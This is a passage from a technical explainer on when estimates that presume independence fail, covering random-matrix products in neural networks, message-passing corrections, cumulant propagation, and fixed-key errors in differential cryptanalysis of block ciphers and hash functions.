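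However, positive and negative covariances can cancel. Suppose four parts compute f, f again, h and −h, where f and h are independent with variance 1. Their sum is 2f, which has variance 4, the same as if all four parts were independent. If we subtract the last part instead of adding it, we get 2f + 2h, which has variance 8. It is therefore worth testing several sums with randomly chosen signs.

Checking variances alone still does not detect the three-bit relation. The sum a + b + c has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, the same as if the bits were independent. The relation shows up only in the full distribution, where the sum is never 1 or 3.

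### Removing components jointly

Removing components together can reveal backups that never show up in normal runs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Removing a known group first reduces the search to a few measurements per remaining head.

The results also depend on what replaces the removed output. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zeros can strongly affect the rescaling step and even raise the correct token's score. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual replacements weaken the signal by different amounts on different prompts, and sometimes reverse it. Joint removal is therefore better for finding candidates than for measuring how they affect the average of the original computation. We can then measure a candidate's covariance with the other parts in normal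 runs, or work it out from the weights.

### Searching for algebraic identities

An identity can prove that two parts of a computation always cancel or agree. For example, (a + b)(a − b) expands to a² − b², so subtracting one expression from the other always gives 0.

Expanding large polynomials can take too long, but random tests work unusually well for them. If two different polynomials have degree at most d, and we choose each variable at random from m numbers, they agree with probability at most d/m (the Schwartz–Zippel lemma). For polynomials of degree 10 and a million possible values, the chance that an exact test wrongly suggests an identity is at most 1 in 100,000.

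Logic circuits have no such guarantee, because two circuits can differ on just one of their 2ⁿ inputs. Checking whether they ever differ means checking whether the XOR of their outputs is ever 1, which is the NP-complete problem from the previous section.

Exact XOR relations, including the three-bit one, are much easier to find because we don't have to test 166 million groups. We record the value of every gate on each run and treat each run as an equation. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, then finds every XOR relation that held on all the runs, however many gates it involves. For a circuit with 1,000 gates, 1,100 runs are enough to rule out essentially all the false relations that hold about half the time.

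But elimination finds only relations that held on every run. A relation that holds on 99% of inputs would fail on about 11 of the 1,100 runs, so elimination would discard it, even though it could change an estimate almost as much as an exact relation.

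## Handling long matrix products and reused weights

A weak dependence between factors can cause a large error in the estimate when a computation multiplies many of them. Suppose a signal passes through 100 layers, and each layer multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, so each factor averages 1. If the factors are independent, the product also averages 1, and the default estimate of the mean is right.

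But almost no run ends near 1. A typical run has about 50 factors of each kind, which shrink the signal to 0.75⁵⁰ of its original size, or about 6 ten-millionths. Only about one run in 300 leaves the signal larger than it started. The mean is 1 because of very rare runs with about 75 factors of 1.5, which enlarge the signal by a factor of several hundred thousand. Even rarer runs, with about 90 factors of 1.5, raise the mean of the squared product to 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion. A thousand samples would usually average less than 0.1, so the sampling test from earlier would reject a correct estimate.

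Now suppose we draw one factor and use it in every layer. The product is then either 0.5¹⁰⁰ or 1.5¹⁰⁰. Its mean is about 2 × 10¹⁷, but the default estimate is still 1.

| How we draw the factors | Mean of the product | Typical product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 factors, one per layer | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 factors, each serving two layers | 70,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 factor for all the layers | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ or 4 × 10¹⁷ |

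In the middle row, two layers that share a factor have a covariance of only 0.25. This raises the mean of their product from 1 to 1.25, and the mean of the product of 50 such pairs from 1 to 1.25⁵⁰.

Two errors are easy to confuse here. The first is to expect a typical product of independent factors to be near 1 because its mean is 1. The mean is correct, but estimating the typical size requires averaging the logarithms of the factors. The logarithm of one factor averages −0.144, so 100 layers give −14.4, and the typical product is about e^(−14.4), or 6 × 10⁻⁷. The second error is to expect a mean of 1 when layers share a factor. This wrongly assumes independence, so the mean itself has to be corrected.

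### Growth rates of matrix products

The layers of a neural network multiply their inputs by matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. A matrix's *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the most the matrix can stretch any vector.

Suppose every layer triples lengths in one direction of a plane and divides them by three in the perpendicular direction. Its singular values are 3 and 1/3. The growth over 100 layers depends on how these directions line up from one layer to the next:

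| Direction that each layer stretches | Growth of a vector that starts in the first layer's stretched direction |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Alternating between the two | None |
| A new random direction each time | Typically about 10²² |

In the last row, the typical growth per layer is the average of 3 and 1/3, or about 1.67. All three rows have the same singular values, so determining the growth also requires information about alignment.

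In 1960, Hillel Furstenberg and Harry Kesten gave general conditions under which a long product of random matrices has a definite growth rate. Under these conditions, the logarithm of the product's largest singular value, divided by the number of matrices, settles to a constant. This extends the rule of averaging logarithms from numbers to matrices, but the constant is usually smaller than the average logarithm of each matrix's largest singular value. In the example with random directions, the constant is 0.51, while the average is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. Cohen and Newman, in *The Stability of Large Random Matrices and Their Products*, showed that when the entries are independent and normally distributed, every starting vector grows at the same rate.

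Multiplying singular values can mislead even when a matrix's entries are independent. Take an n × n matrix whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/n. When n is large, its singular values spread between 0 and 2, so multiplying the largest ones suggests that a product could double a vector's length at every layer. Isopi and Newman (1992), in *The Triangle Law for Lyapunov Exponents of Large Random Matrices*, proved that the growth factors per layer of a long product instead lie between 0 and 1, with a density that rises linearly toward 1. The largest sustained growth is a factor of about 1 per layer because the few directions that one layer stretches most are unrelated to those that the next layer stretches most.

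Determinants are an exception, because the determinant of a product always equals the product of the determinants. The absolute value of a determinant is also the product of the matrix's singular values. The average logarithm is therefore −1/2 both for the singular values of one large matrix and for the growth factors of a long product.

### How fluctuations grow with depth

A product of large random matrices can have a typical size well below its mean, as the product of 100 numbers did. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated this difference for networks with many layers and many neurons per layer.

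They multiplied a fixed vector by d random n × n matrices, scaled so that the vector's squared length averages 1 at every step. They proved that the logarithm of the final squared length approximately follows a bell curve with mean −β/2 and variance β. For linear layers, β is about 2d/n. For ReLU networks, β is about 5d/n, and the squared length measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in its input.

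We can derive both values of β from a single layer. A linear layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance about 2/n. The logarithm of this factor has mean −1/n and variance 2/n, and the logarithms add up over the layers. A ReLU switches off about half the neurons at random, so the weights need twice the variance to compensate. Together, these changes raise the variance of the factor to 5/n.

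The table gives the results for ReLU networks. The mean squared length is 1 in every row.

| Depth divided by width | β | Typical squared length | Mean of the square of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 150 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.00005 | 5 × 10⁸ |

A network with 10 layers of 80 neurons should therefore fluctuate about as much as one with 100 layers of 800. The shape of the distribution we draw the weights from matters little, provided it is symmetric around zero.

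The ratio also explains why two reasonable approximations disagree. If we fix the depth and let the width grow without limit, β goes to 0 and the squared length is always 1. If we fix the width and keep adding normally distributed layers, the typical squared length shrinks toward 0. An estimate from either limit can be badly wrong for a network whose depth and width are comparable.

These fluctuations come from the random choice of weights, so they limit what we can predict about a network if we know only the distribution its weights were drawn from. An estimator that uses the actual weights can do better.

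### Free independence

Ordinary independence is the wrong rule for averaging products of matrices, because the order of multiplication matters. If X and Y are independent numbers, we can rearrange XYXY as X²Y², so its average is the average of X² times the average of Y², but we cannot rearrange a product of matrices this way.

The suitable rule for large random matrices is *free independence*, or freeness. Write φ(A) for the average of the diagonal entries of a matrix A, which plays the part of its mean. If A and B are free, then

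φ(ABAB) = φ(A²)·φ(B)² + φ(A)²·φ(B²) − φ(A)²·φ(B)².

Suppose A and B are large matrices, each of which reverses half of a set of perpendicular axes and leaves the other half unchanged. Then φ(A) and φ(B) are both 0, and A² and B² are both the identity. If A and B use the same axes, ABAB is also the identity, so φ(ABAB) is 1, as it would be for independent numbers that equal +1 or −1. If we instead rotate B's axes at random, A and B become nearly free and φ(ABAB) is close to 0.

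The cumulant rule for products has a version for free matrices, in which we list only the ways of dividing the factors into groups that don't cross, rather than every division as we did for numbers. For example, four factors can be paired in three ways. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth makes the pairs cross, so that pairing contributes nothing and two remain.

*Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) gives an example of the difference. For a large symmetric n × n random matrix A whose entries have variance 1/n, the average diagonal entries of A², A⁴ and A⁶ approach 1, 2 and 5. The second, fourth and sixth moments of a standard normal variable are 1, 3 and 15.

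Freeness also gives the right singular values for a product. The largest singular value of a product of d independent random matrices approaches √((d + 1)^(d+1)/d^d) as the matrices get larger. For two matrices this is about 2.6, whereas multiplying their individual largest singular values gives 4. For 100 matrices it is about 17, and multiplying gives about 10³⁰.

Researchers had used free independence to calculate the singular values of a neural network's *Jacobian*, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. These calculations helped them choose starting weights that let them train networks with 10,000 layers. But they had checked only by experiment that the weights were freely independent of the neurons' signals, which depend on those same weights. Yang proved this for random weights in essentially any network design, as the width goes to infinity. The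 proof doesn't cover trained weights. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, so it doesn't capture the fluctuations that Hanin and Nica found.

### A matrix followed by its own transpose

In the table of 100 factors, reuse changed the mean by many orders of magnitude. The effect of reusing a large random matrix depends on how the computation reuses it.

Let W be an n × n matrix whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/n. If we multiply a fixed vector x by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, the average result over W is x. If we replace Wᵀ with a fresh random matrix, the average is 0.

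Each entry of WᵀWx contains n terms in which an entry of W multiplies itself, and each of these squares averages 1/n. Presuming independence replaces each average with 0, an error of only 1/n. But the n errors have the same sign, so they add up to 1 whatever the size of n, and the estimate misses a term equal to the matching entry of x. The remaining terms behave like random noise. If the entries of x have a mean square of 1, then WᵀWx is approximately x + g, where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The mean square of its entries is about 2, compared with 1 if Wᵀ were replaced by a fresh matrix.

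Yang gives a general rule for this situation. Suppose a computation uses Wx to produce a vector u and then multiplies u by Wᵀ. The result is approximately

Wᵀu ≈ c·x + noise,

where c is the average derivative of the entries of u with respect to the matching entries of Wx. The noise is what we would get by presuming that Wᵀ is a fresh matrix. If a computation has multiplied several earlier vectors by W, each adds a term of its own.

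Applying a ReLU in between gives c = 1/2, because the ReLU has slope 1 for half its inputs and slope 0 for the rest. If we square each entry instead, the slopes average 0, so c = 0 and the default needs no correction.

Reusing W without its transpose is often harmless. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, compared a network that applies the same matrix L times with one that uses L independent matrices. For a fixed L, their outputs have the same distribution in the limit of large width. Repeated multiplication by one matrix does eventually amplify the directions that it enlarges most, but only at a depth that increases with the width. This is because a wide random matrix enlarges those directions only slightly, and the starting vector has very little component along them.

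The two networks do differ if each layer adds its result to its input, as many modern networks do. After two such layers with the same matrix, the output is

x + 2Wx + W²x.

In a wide network, x, Wx and W²x are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. If x has length 1, the output x + 2Wx + W²x has squared length 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. With two independent matrices, the output is the sum of four nearly perpendicular vectors, so its squared length is 4. The difference comes from the repeated Wx, an exact copy of the kind described in the previous section. After ten layers, the squared length is about 185,000 with the reused matrix and 1,024 with independent matrices.

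### The gradient independence assumption

Training a network requires its *gradient*, which describes how the output changes when we change each weight slightly. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing it, works backward through the layers and multiplies by the transpose of every matrix that the forward calculation used.

Theorists often predict the typical size of gradients in random networks by making the *gradient independence assumption*, which replaces each transpose with a fresh random matrix. The predictions are often accurate, even though the example of WᵀWx makes the assumption look unsafe. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) reports excellent agreement with simulations, even for networks that rescale each neuron's signal using its statistics over a batch of inputs. Yang's 2019 proof does not cover that kind of rescaling.

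Yang proved that, for many other designs, the assumption gives correct results if the final layer's weights have mean 0 and are independent of all the others. Backpropagation starts by multiplying by these weights, so their random signs carry over to the terms in which an entry of W is multiplied by itself, and those terms cancel instead of adding up.

Without random signs, the gradient independence assumption can fail. Suppose a network computes Wx, squares each entry, and outputs half the sum of the squares. Its gradient with respect to x is WᵀWx. If every entry of x is 1, the entries of the gradient average 1, but assuming gradient independence gives an average of 0 and half the correct mean square. Making the network wider doesn't help. A similar problem can arise in practical networks whose final layer averages all the neurons, since averaging gives them equal positive weights.

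Yang also derived gradient formulas for a recurrent network called an LSTM, which applies the same weights at every time step. He ran two random LSTMs with 1,000 neurons for 100 steps and followed their gradients back through the last 20. The curves for the predicted and measured average sizes were indistinguishable. An estimate can therefore be accurate even when weights are reused, provided that the formula accounts for any terms that fail to cancel.

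### Correcting an algorithm that reuses one matrix

Yang's rule corrects the estimate. In signal processing, researchers instead changed the computation so that the estimate based on independence is accurate.

Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, studied how to recover an unknown list of N numbers, most of them 0, from n measurements, where n is smaller than N. Each measurement is a random weighted sum of the unknowns, so the measurements are y = Ax₀, where A is a random matrix and x₀ is the unknown list. One fast method, called iterative thresholding, repeats three steps:

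1. Calculate the residual, the part of y that the current guess doesn't explain.
2. Multiply the residual by Aᵀ and add the result to the guess.
3. Move every entry toward 0 by a fixed amount, and set the small ones to exactly 0.

On the first pass, Aᵀy equals x₀ plus an error that behaves like independent normal noise. The third step removes much of this noise, because most entries of x₀ are 0. If the error were fresh noise on every pass, a simple formula called *state evolution* would predict the error remaining after each pass. It would also predict that this method could recover signals from as few measurements as linear programming needs, while running much faster.

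In simulations the prediction failed, and iterative thresholding needed more measurements even with the best settings. The second guess depends on A, so multiplying by A and Aᵀ again does not produce fresh noise. Donoho and colleagues found that they could solve the problem by adding a multiple of the previous residual to the current one, which statistical physicists call the *Onsager correction*. For this thresholding rule, the multiple is the number of nonzero entries in the current guess divided by the number of measurements. If the guess has 100 nonzero entries and there are 500 measurements, the algorithm adds 20% of the previous residual.

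With this term, state evolution accurately predicted the error, the number of nonzero entries, and how many entries the algorithm wrongly set to 0 or wrongly kept. In tests on signals with 1,000 entries, the corrected algorithm succeeded and failed on the same range of problems as linear programming. The term adds almost no computation.

The approximation WᵀWx ≈ x + g shows why this works. Reuse adds a known multiple of an earlier vector, so subtracting that multiple leaves only the noise. Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2021), in *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, describe the same correction for a symmetric matrix W:

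next vector = W·f(current vector) − b·f(previous vector).

Here b is the average slope of the function f at the current vector, the same kind of average used in Yang's rule. As the matrix grows, the entries at any fixed step approach the distribution they would have if the algorithm drew a new matrix at each step. But vectors from different steps remain correlated, whereas with new matrices they would be nearly independent, so an estimate that combines several steps has to track those correlations.

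The correction also depends on the kind of matrix. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* mentions variants for random matrices with other distributions of singular values. The version in *Generalized Orthogonal Approximate Message-Passing for Sublinear Sparsity* (2025) uses information from every earlier iteration.

Recent work has examined the origin and limits of the Onsager correction. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) connects approximate message passing to a theorem that researchers already used to predict the error of methods such as linear programming. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) studies how to recover a signal from measurements without their signs or phases, starting from a random guess. The correction cancels only the leading part of the dependence on earlier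 steps, and the main difficulty in the analysis is controlling the remainder.

We can change the algorithm only if we are designing it. To estimate what an existing network does, we have to keep its computation fixed and correct the estimate.

### When depth grows with width

Cumulant propagation, the method from the second section, uses the network's actual weights. If a linear network applies W and then Wᵀ, the method multiplies the means and covariances by those exact matrices, which avoids the error described above of treating Wᵀ as independent of W.

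Reusing weights can still make it unsafe to ignore covariances between neurons. Suppose a wide network applies W, then a ReLU, then Wᵀ, and its inputs are independent standard normal numbers. If we track only means and variances, we estimate the variance of each output as about 0.34, but the true variance is about 0.59. The missing 0.25 comes from many small covariances, whose contributions Wᵀ adds up with the same sign. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, but tracking the covariances removes it. If the second matrix were independent of the first, the contributions would mostly cancel and the simpler estimate would be accurate. Wu and colleagues assume independent weights in every layer for their guarantees, and list other weight distributions as an open problem.

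Even with independent weights, errors accumulate with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n, the squared error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most

c·(L/n)ᴷ,

where K is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks and c depends only on K. If this limit describes the actual error, doubling the depth makes the error 8 times larger when K is 3, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase.

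They based the conjecture on a rough analysis of the errors and checked it in their experiments. In the deeper networks, the squared error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ, as expected. The error of sampling does not increase with depth, and this difference helps explain why the method did so much better than sampling with 2 hidden layers but could fall behind with 8.

The same ratio of depth to width governs the fluctuations that Hanin and Nica studied. But their theorem doesn't prove the conjecture, because they fix the input and vary the weights, while Wu and colleagues do the reverse.

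If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n stays constant, so the conjecture no longer implies that the error shrinks as networks get larger. Tracking higher cumulants might reduce the error, but the constant c may grow with K, and each additional order multiplies the computation by about n. The faster, factored version of the algorithm also loses its advantage in deep networks, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the depth.

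When the Alignment Research Center published these results in 2026, it was still an open problem to match sampling on random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. Wu and colleagues believe some method can keep its error from growing with depth without using samples, but they have not found one.

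## Judging independence estimates for hash functions and ciphers

In a neural network, errors from presuming independence can build up with depth, but designers of cryptographic hash functions use depth to break up any relations between bits. A hash function repeats a simple mixing step many times to turn an input into a short string of bits that should look random. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, repeats its step 64 times and outputs 256 bits.

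The default estimate is accurate for most simple statistics of a hash function's output, because the designers tried to remove every correlation they knew how to find. For the same reason, any structure that remains is hard to find, which makes errors in the estimate hard to correct.

### An input that gives all zeros

Does any 256-bit input make SHA-256 output 256 zeros? The Alignment Research Center's 2022 paper estimates the chance by presuming independence at three stages:

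1. Treat the inputs of every operation as independent. Essentially every intermediate bit is then 1 half the time, and so is every output bit.
2. Treat the 256 output bits as independent. Any given input then produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.
3. Treat different inputs as independent. There are 2²⁵⁶ of them, so the probability that they all fail is (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶) raised to the power 2²⁵⁶. This is about 1/e, or 37%.

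The chance that at least one such input exists is therefore about 63%.

Finding one would raise the estimate to 100%, but trying inputs at random would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A discovery about the function's structure could change the estimate without any search. The table lists four hypothetical discoveries of this kind, with independence presumed for everything else.

| Imagined discovery about SHA-256 on 256-bit inputs | Revised chance |
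|---|---|
| Every input gives a different output | 100% |
| One input bit never affects the output | 39% |
| The output always has an even number of 1s | 86% |
| The output always has an odd number of 1s | 0% |

In all four cases, each output bit could still be 1 exactly half the time, so testing the bits one by one would show nothing wrong. If instead every output bit were 0 with probability 0.501, the estimate would rise to 81%, but a few million runs would reveal the bias. Those runs would not reveal a secret input that a designer had planted to give all zeros.

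The best evidence about how independence estimates fail comes from cryptanalysis, the study of weaknesses in ciphers and hash functions. Cryptanalysts have multiplied small probabilities as if the events were independent since about 1990, and they can now calculate some of the true values.

### Multiplying probabilities round by round

A block cipher scrambles a block of bits by repeating a simple *round*. A typical round XORs some bits of a secret key into the block, replaces small groups of bits using a lookup table called an S-box, and then mixes or rearranges the results.

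In differential cryptanalysis, researchers consider two inputs that differ in chosen bits and ask how likely the outputs are to differ in a particular way. XORing the same key into both inputs leaves their difference unchanged, so researchers can follow differences without knowing the key. An S-box is less predictable because it turns one difference into another only for some inputs. For example, the S-box of the cipher GIFT turns a certain difference into another for 4 of its 16 possible inputs, a probability of 1/4.

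A characteristic, or informally a path, is a list of the differences after every round. Cryptanalysts estimate the chance that a pair of inputs follows a path by multiplying the chances for the individual rounds.

Xuejia Lai, James Massey and Sean Murphy justified this in 1991. They defined a *Markov cipher* as one where the chance that a difference passes through a round, averaged over the round's key, does not depend on the actual input values. If the round keys are also random and independent, the product of the rounds' chances equals the path's average chance over all keys. Passing one round may force some bits to particular values, but a fresh key randomizes those bits before the next round.

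Real ciphers depart from these conditions because they derive all the round keys from one master key. Anyone using a cipher also has one fixed key, and the chance for that key may differ from the average over keys. Cryptanalysts therefore added the *hypothesis of stochastic equivalence*, which states that the chance for almost every key is close to the average.

Linear cryptanalysis follows the XOR of chosen bits instead of a difference. If a relation between bits holds with probability p, its correlation is 2p − 1, which is 0 when p = 1/2. By the *piling-up lemma*, XORing independent relations multiplies their correlations. For example, two independent relations that each hold with probability 3/4 have correlations of 1/2, so their XOR has a correlation of 1/4 and holds with probability 5/8.

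In *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model* (2022), Beyne and Rijmen pointed out that for linear relations, the correlation across the whole cipher is exactly the sum of the products along all possible paths, even for a fixed key. The key determines the sign of each product, so two paths with products of size 2⁻¹⁰ could add up to 2⁻⁹ for one key and cancel for another. The usual formula for differences also adds up products, but it is only an approximation.

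### Two rounds with a chance of 2⁻¹⁰ each

Suppose a path has two rounds and a random pair of inputs passes each round with probability 2⁻¹⁰. The default estimate for the path is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

| How the rounds are related | True chance of the final difference |
|---|---|
| Independent, with only one path | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Passing the first round makes it impossible to pass the second | 0 |
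| Passing the first round guarantees passing the second | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Independent, but 64 such paths end in the same difference | 2⁻¹⁴ |

The conditions contradict each other if, for example, every pair that passes the first round has a certain bit equal to 1 and the second round requires that bit to be 0. If the cipher XORs a key bit into that position between the rounds, the contradiction affects only half the keys. The chance is then 0 for those keys and 2⁻¹⁹ for the others, so the average over all keys is still 2⁻²⁰ even though no key has that chance.

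In the last row, the product is correct for each path, but it counts only one of the 64 paths. A pair of inputs can follow only one path, so the total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all 64.

Several of these errors can occur together. Beyne and Rijmen mention the extreme case of a second round that undoes the first, so that the original difference always returns. Suppose the first round can produce 1,024 differences, each with probability 2⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the two rounds' probabilities gives 2⁻²⁰ for each path, and these add up to 2⁻¹⁰. But the second round always reverses the first, so each path actually has probability 2⁻¹⁰, and the total is 1.

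### Recorded failures for fixed keys

In DES, a US encryption standard from the 1970s, two neighboring S-boxes read the same bit of the block, each after XORing in its own key bit. This shared input can make a path's probability depend on the key. For a well-known two-round path, multiplying the S-box probabilities gives about 0.0043. Beyne and Rijmen calculate that the true probability is 1.6 times that if the two key bits differ and 0.4 times that if they match.

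A 13-round path repeats this pattern six times. For one key in 64, the factor is 1.6 every time, so the path is about 17 times as likely as the product suggests. The factor is 0.4 every time for another key in 64, making the path about 1/244 as likely as the product suggests. The factors average 1, so the product is right on average across keys, like the mean of the 100 random factors in the previous section. For a key with three factors of each kind, the path is only about a quarter as likely as that average.

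More recent ciphers for small devices often do less mixing in each round and derive their round keys more simply, so conditions from one round are more likely to affect the next. In *Mind Your Path*, Peyrin and Tan (2022) checked paths from eight articles about two such ciphers, SKINNY and GIFT. They found that 21 of the 43 SKINNY paths and one of the 15 GIFT paths were impossible for every key. Only one of the SKINNY paths and five of the GIFT paths worked for at least half the keys.

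The impossible GIFT path covers 18 rounds, and its step probabilities multiply to 2⁻¹⁰⁹. Nageler, Ghosh and colleagues, in *AutoDiVer* (2025), traced the contradiction to a single wire between two S-boxes. A pair can follow the path through the first S-box only if the output is 9, 10, 12 or 15, four-bit numbers whose leading bit is 1. It can follow the path through the second only if the input is 1, 3, 5 or 7, whose leading bit is 0. The wire connects the two leading bits, and the cipher adds no key bit there, so no key can resolve the contradiction.

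The same kind of dependence can make a path much more likely for some keys. Chang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such a path in GIFT-64, the version of GIFT with 64-bit blocks, for two inputs that use related keys. The table compares this path with four others. Each path is impossible for keys outside the share in the third column.

| Cipher and rounds | Product | Share of keys that allow the path | Typical chance for those keys | Source |
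|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECTANGLE, 14 | 2⁻⁶¹ | 1/2 | About 2⁻⁶⁰ | Beyne and Rijmen |
| SKINNY-64, 7 | 2⁻⁵² | 1/64 | 2⁻⁴⁶ | Peyrin and Tan |
| Midori64, 5 | 2⁻⁵² | 1/131,072 | 2⁻³⁵ | Nageler and colleagues |
| GIFT-64, 13 | 2⁻⁶² | 1/16 | 2⁻⁵⁶ | Peyrin and Tan |
| GIFT-64, 18 | 2⁻⁵⁸ | About 1/28 | About 2⁻⁵⁰ | Chang and colleagues |

In the first three rows, multiplying the share of keys by their typical chance gives the product, so the estimate is right on average but wrong for every individual key. For the Midori64 path, the estimate is too low by a factor of 131,072 for a few keys and too high for the rest, whose true chance is zero.

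In the two GIFT-64 rows, the product is wrong even as an estimate of the average. Nageler and colleagues attribute the 13-round error to GIFT-64's reuse of key bits. Two of the path's conditions on the key arise in early rounds and again eight rounds later. A key that meets them the first time also meets them the second time, but the product includes their probabilities both times, which makes it four times lower than the true average of 2⁻⁶⁰.

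Averaging over keys also can't help where a cipher adds no key between two steps. SPEEDY, for example, has no key between consecutive steps within a round. *Improved Differential Cryptanalysis of SPEEDY* reports that, as a result, nearly all published attacks on the cipher rely on incorrectly calculated probabilities, and that several of the true probabilities are zero.

Hash functions usually have no secret key, so the failure of the independence estimate for KNOT is especially relevant to them. KNOT is a family of scrambling functions for encryption and hashing, with fixed constants in place of round keys. For one 10-round difference, presuming independence gave the five main paths a total probability of 5 × 2⁻⁵⁶. Beyne and Rijmen showed that all five are impossible with KNOT's actual constants. With certain other constants, the total would have been about 5 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or 64 times the estimate.

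Such errors can go unnoticed for years because the probabilities are too small to test by sampling. But these errors are only weak evidence against the SHA-256 estimate. Cryptanalysts search for unusually likely paths, which impose many conditions on particular bits, and an error in the estimate for one of these paths does not show that a hash function's outputs are biased.

The product is also often accurate as an average. Nageler and colleagues estimated the average chance of an eight-round path in the cipher WARP at 2^(−77.87), compared with a product of 2^(−78). Boura, Derbez and Germon (2025) found in *Extending the Quasidifferential Framework* that the product matched the average for several paths in AES, even when they accounted for how AES derives its round keys. But for a fixed key, the chance of any two-round path in AES is either zero or one particular nonzero value, so the average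 can still be misleading.

### Adding up many paths

Several paths may lead to the same final difference, so correcting the estimate for one path does not give the total probability of that difference. Boura and colleagues examined 114,688 paths between the same two differences in SKINNY-128. Assuming independence, the paths' probabilities added up to about 2^(−116.5). When they accounted for dependence between rounds, they found that 63,488 of the paths were impossible.

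The total rose to more than 2^(−113.6), over seven times the original estimate, although we might expect it to fall by about half. The surviving paths were, on average, at least 16 times as likely as the average path in the original calculation. Contradictions removed some paths while shared conditions made others more likely, and the second effect was larger.

For a fixed key, the total also depends on whether the same keys allow different paths. Canteaut and Fruchon (2025), in *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours*, describe two extremes. To see how much they differ, return to the 64 paths with an average chance of 2⁻²⁰ each. Suppose each path works for only one key in 64, with a chance of 2⁻¹⁴ for those keys:

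- If the same keys allow all the paths, the total is 2⁻⁸ for one key in 64 and 0 for the rest.
- If different keys allow each path, the total is 2⁻¹⁴ for every key.

The average over keys is 2⁻¹⁴ in both cases. Canteaut and Fruchon use this effect to explain unexpected behavior in the ciphers Midori64 and Scream that persists over any number of rounds. Adding rounds therefore doesn't always bring each key's chance closer to the average.

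### Tracking dependence between rounds

To correct a product, we need to know something about the values of the bits as well as their differences. Peyrin and Tan list the values that each S-box allows and check which keys can connect one round's outputs to the next round's inputs. In one SKINNY path, one condition requires a four-bit piece of the key to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 or 11, and another requires the same piece to be one of the other eight values. Each condition alone allows half the keys. If we presumed the conditions were independent, we would expect a quarter of the keys to meet both, but none can.

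Beyne and Rijmen instead track parities, meaning XORs of chosen bits. Among the pairs that pass a round, some parities may be 0 more often than 1, or the reverse. If passing the next round depends on the same parity, the two rounds are dependent. Multiplying the correlations along a chain of such parities gives a correction to the original product:

chance for a given key = product of the round probabilities + sum of the corrections.

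This formula is exact if we include every chain. Beyne and Rijmen call the chains *quasidifferential trails*. The key bits determine the sign of each correction. No correction is larger than the original product, but there can be very many corrections.

In the two-round example, suppose passing the first round fixes ten bits, and passing the second requires ten bits to have particular values. If the rounds share one of these bits, there is one correction of +2⁻²⁰ or −2⁻²⁰, which makes the chance of passing both rounds 2⁻¹⁹ or 0. If they share all ten, there are 1,023 corrections, one for each nonempty subset of the ten bits. When all the corrections are positive, adding them to the original product of 2⁻²⁰ gives 1,024 × 2⁻²⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰.

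For independent round keys, each correction in the formula is positive for half the keys and negative for the other half, so the corrections cancel and the product is right on average. When round keys are related, some corrections may have the same sign for every key, and these remain in the average. Boura and colleagues extended the method to calculate this average by treating the key as part of the input.

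An earlier experiment on the cipher Speck-64 tests the corrections. Ralph Ankele and Stefan Kölbl tried 2³⁰ pairs of inputs with each of 10,000 keys and counted how many pairs had a particular difference after seven rounds. Multiplying the probabilities along the main path predicts about 512 such pairs per key, but the counts formed two separate groups. Beyne and Rijmen found that a single correction explained most of the variation. It predicts 640 pairs when two particular key bits are equal and 384 when they differ.

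Tracking parities can also reveal relations that a list of allowed values misses. For a three-round part of a SKINNY-64 path, Peyrin and Tan's program reported that 25% of keys allowed the path, each with a chance of 2⁻³⁰. Boura and colleagues found that only 18.75% of keys allowed it, and that a third of those had a chance of 2⁻²⁹. They tested 1,000 of the keys with a chance of 2⁻²⁹ on 2³² pairs each and found an average of 7.998 successes per key. The expected number is 8.

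The program treated a value as unrestricted because the cipher XORed it with an unrestricted value. The second value canceled out in a later combination, and the restriction reappeared. The average over all keys is the same with or without the restriction, so checking the average would not have exposed the mistake.

Calculating every correction is usually impractical, and leaving out the small ones can produce impossible results. Suppose two separate dependences each reduce the chance to 0.2 times the original product. Together they multiply it by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The formula expresses this as

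1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.04.

If we drop the smallest correction, we get −0.6, which would mean a negative probability. Boura and colleagues got negative probabilities for some keys when they ignored small corrections for two SKINNY-128 paths. When they tried to include more corrections, there were too many to process. Their experiments showed that small corrections matter for more than a few keys on some paths, although Beyne and Rijmen had argued that this is usually not the case.

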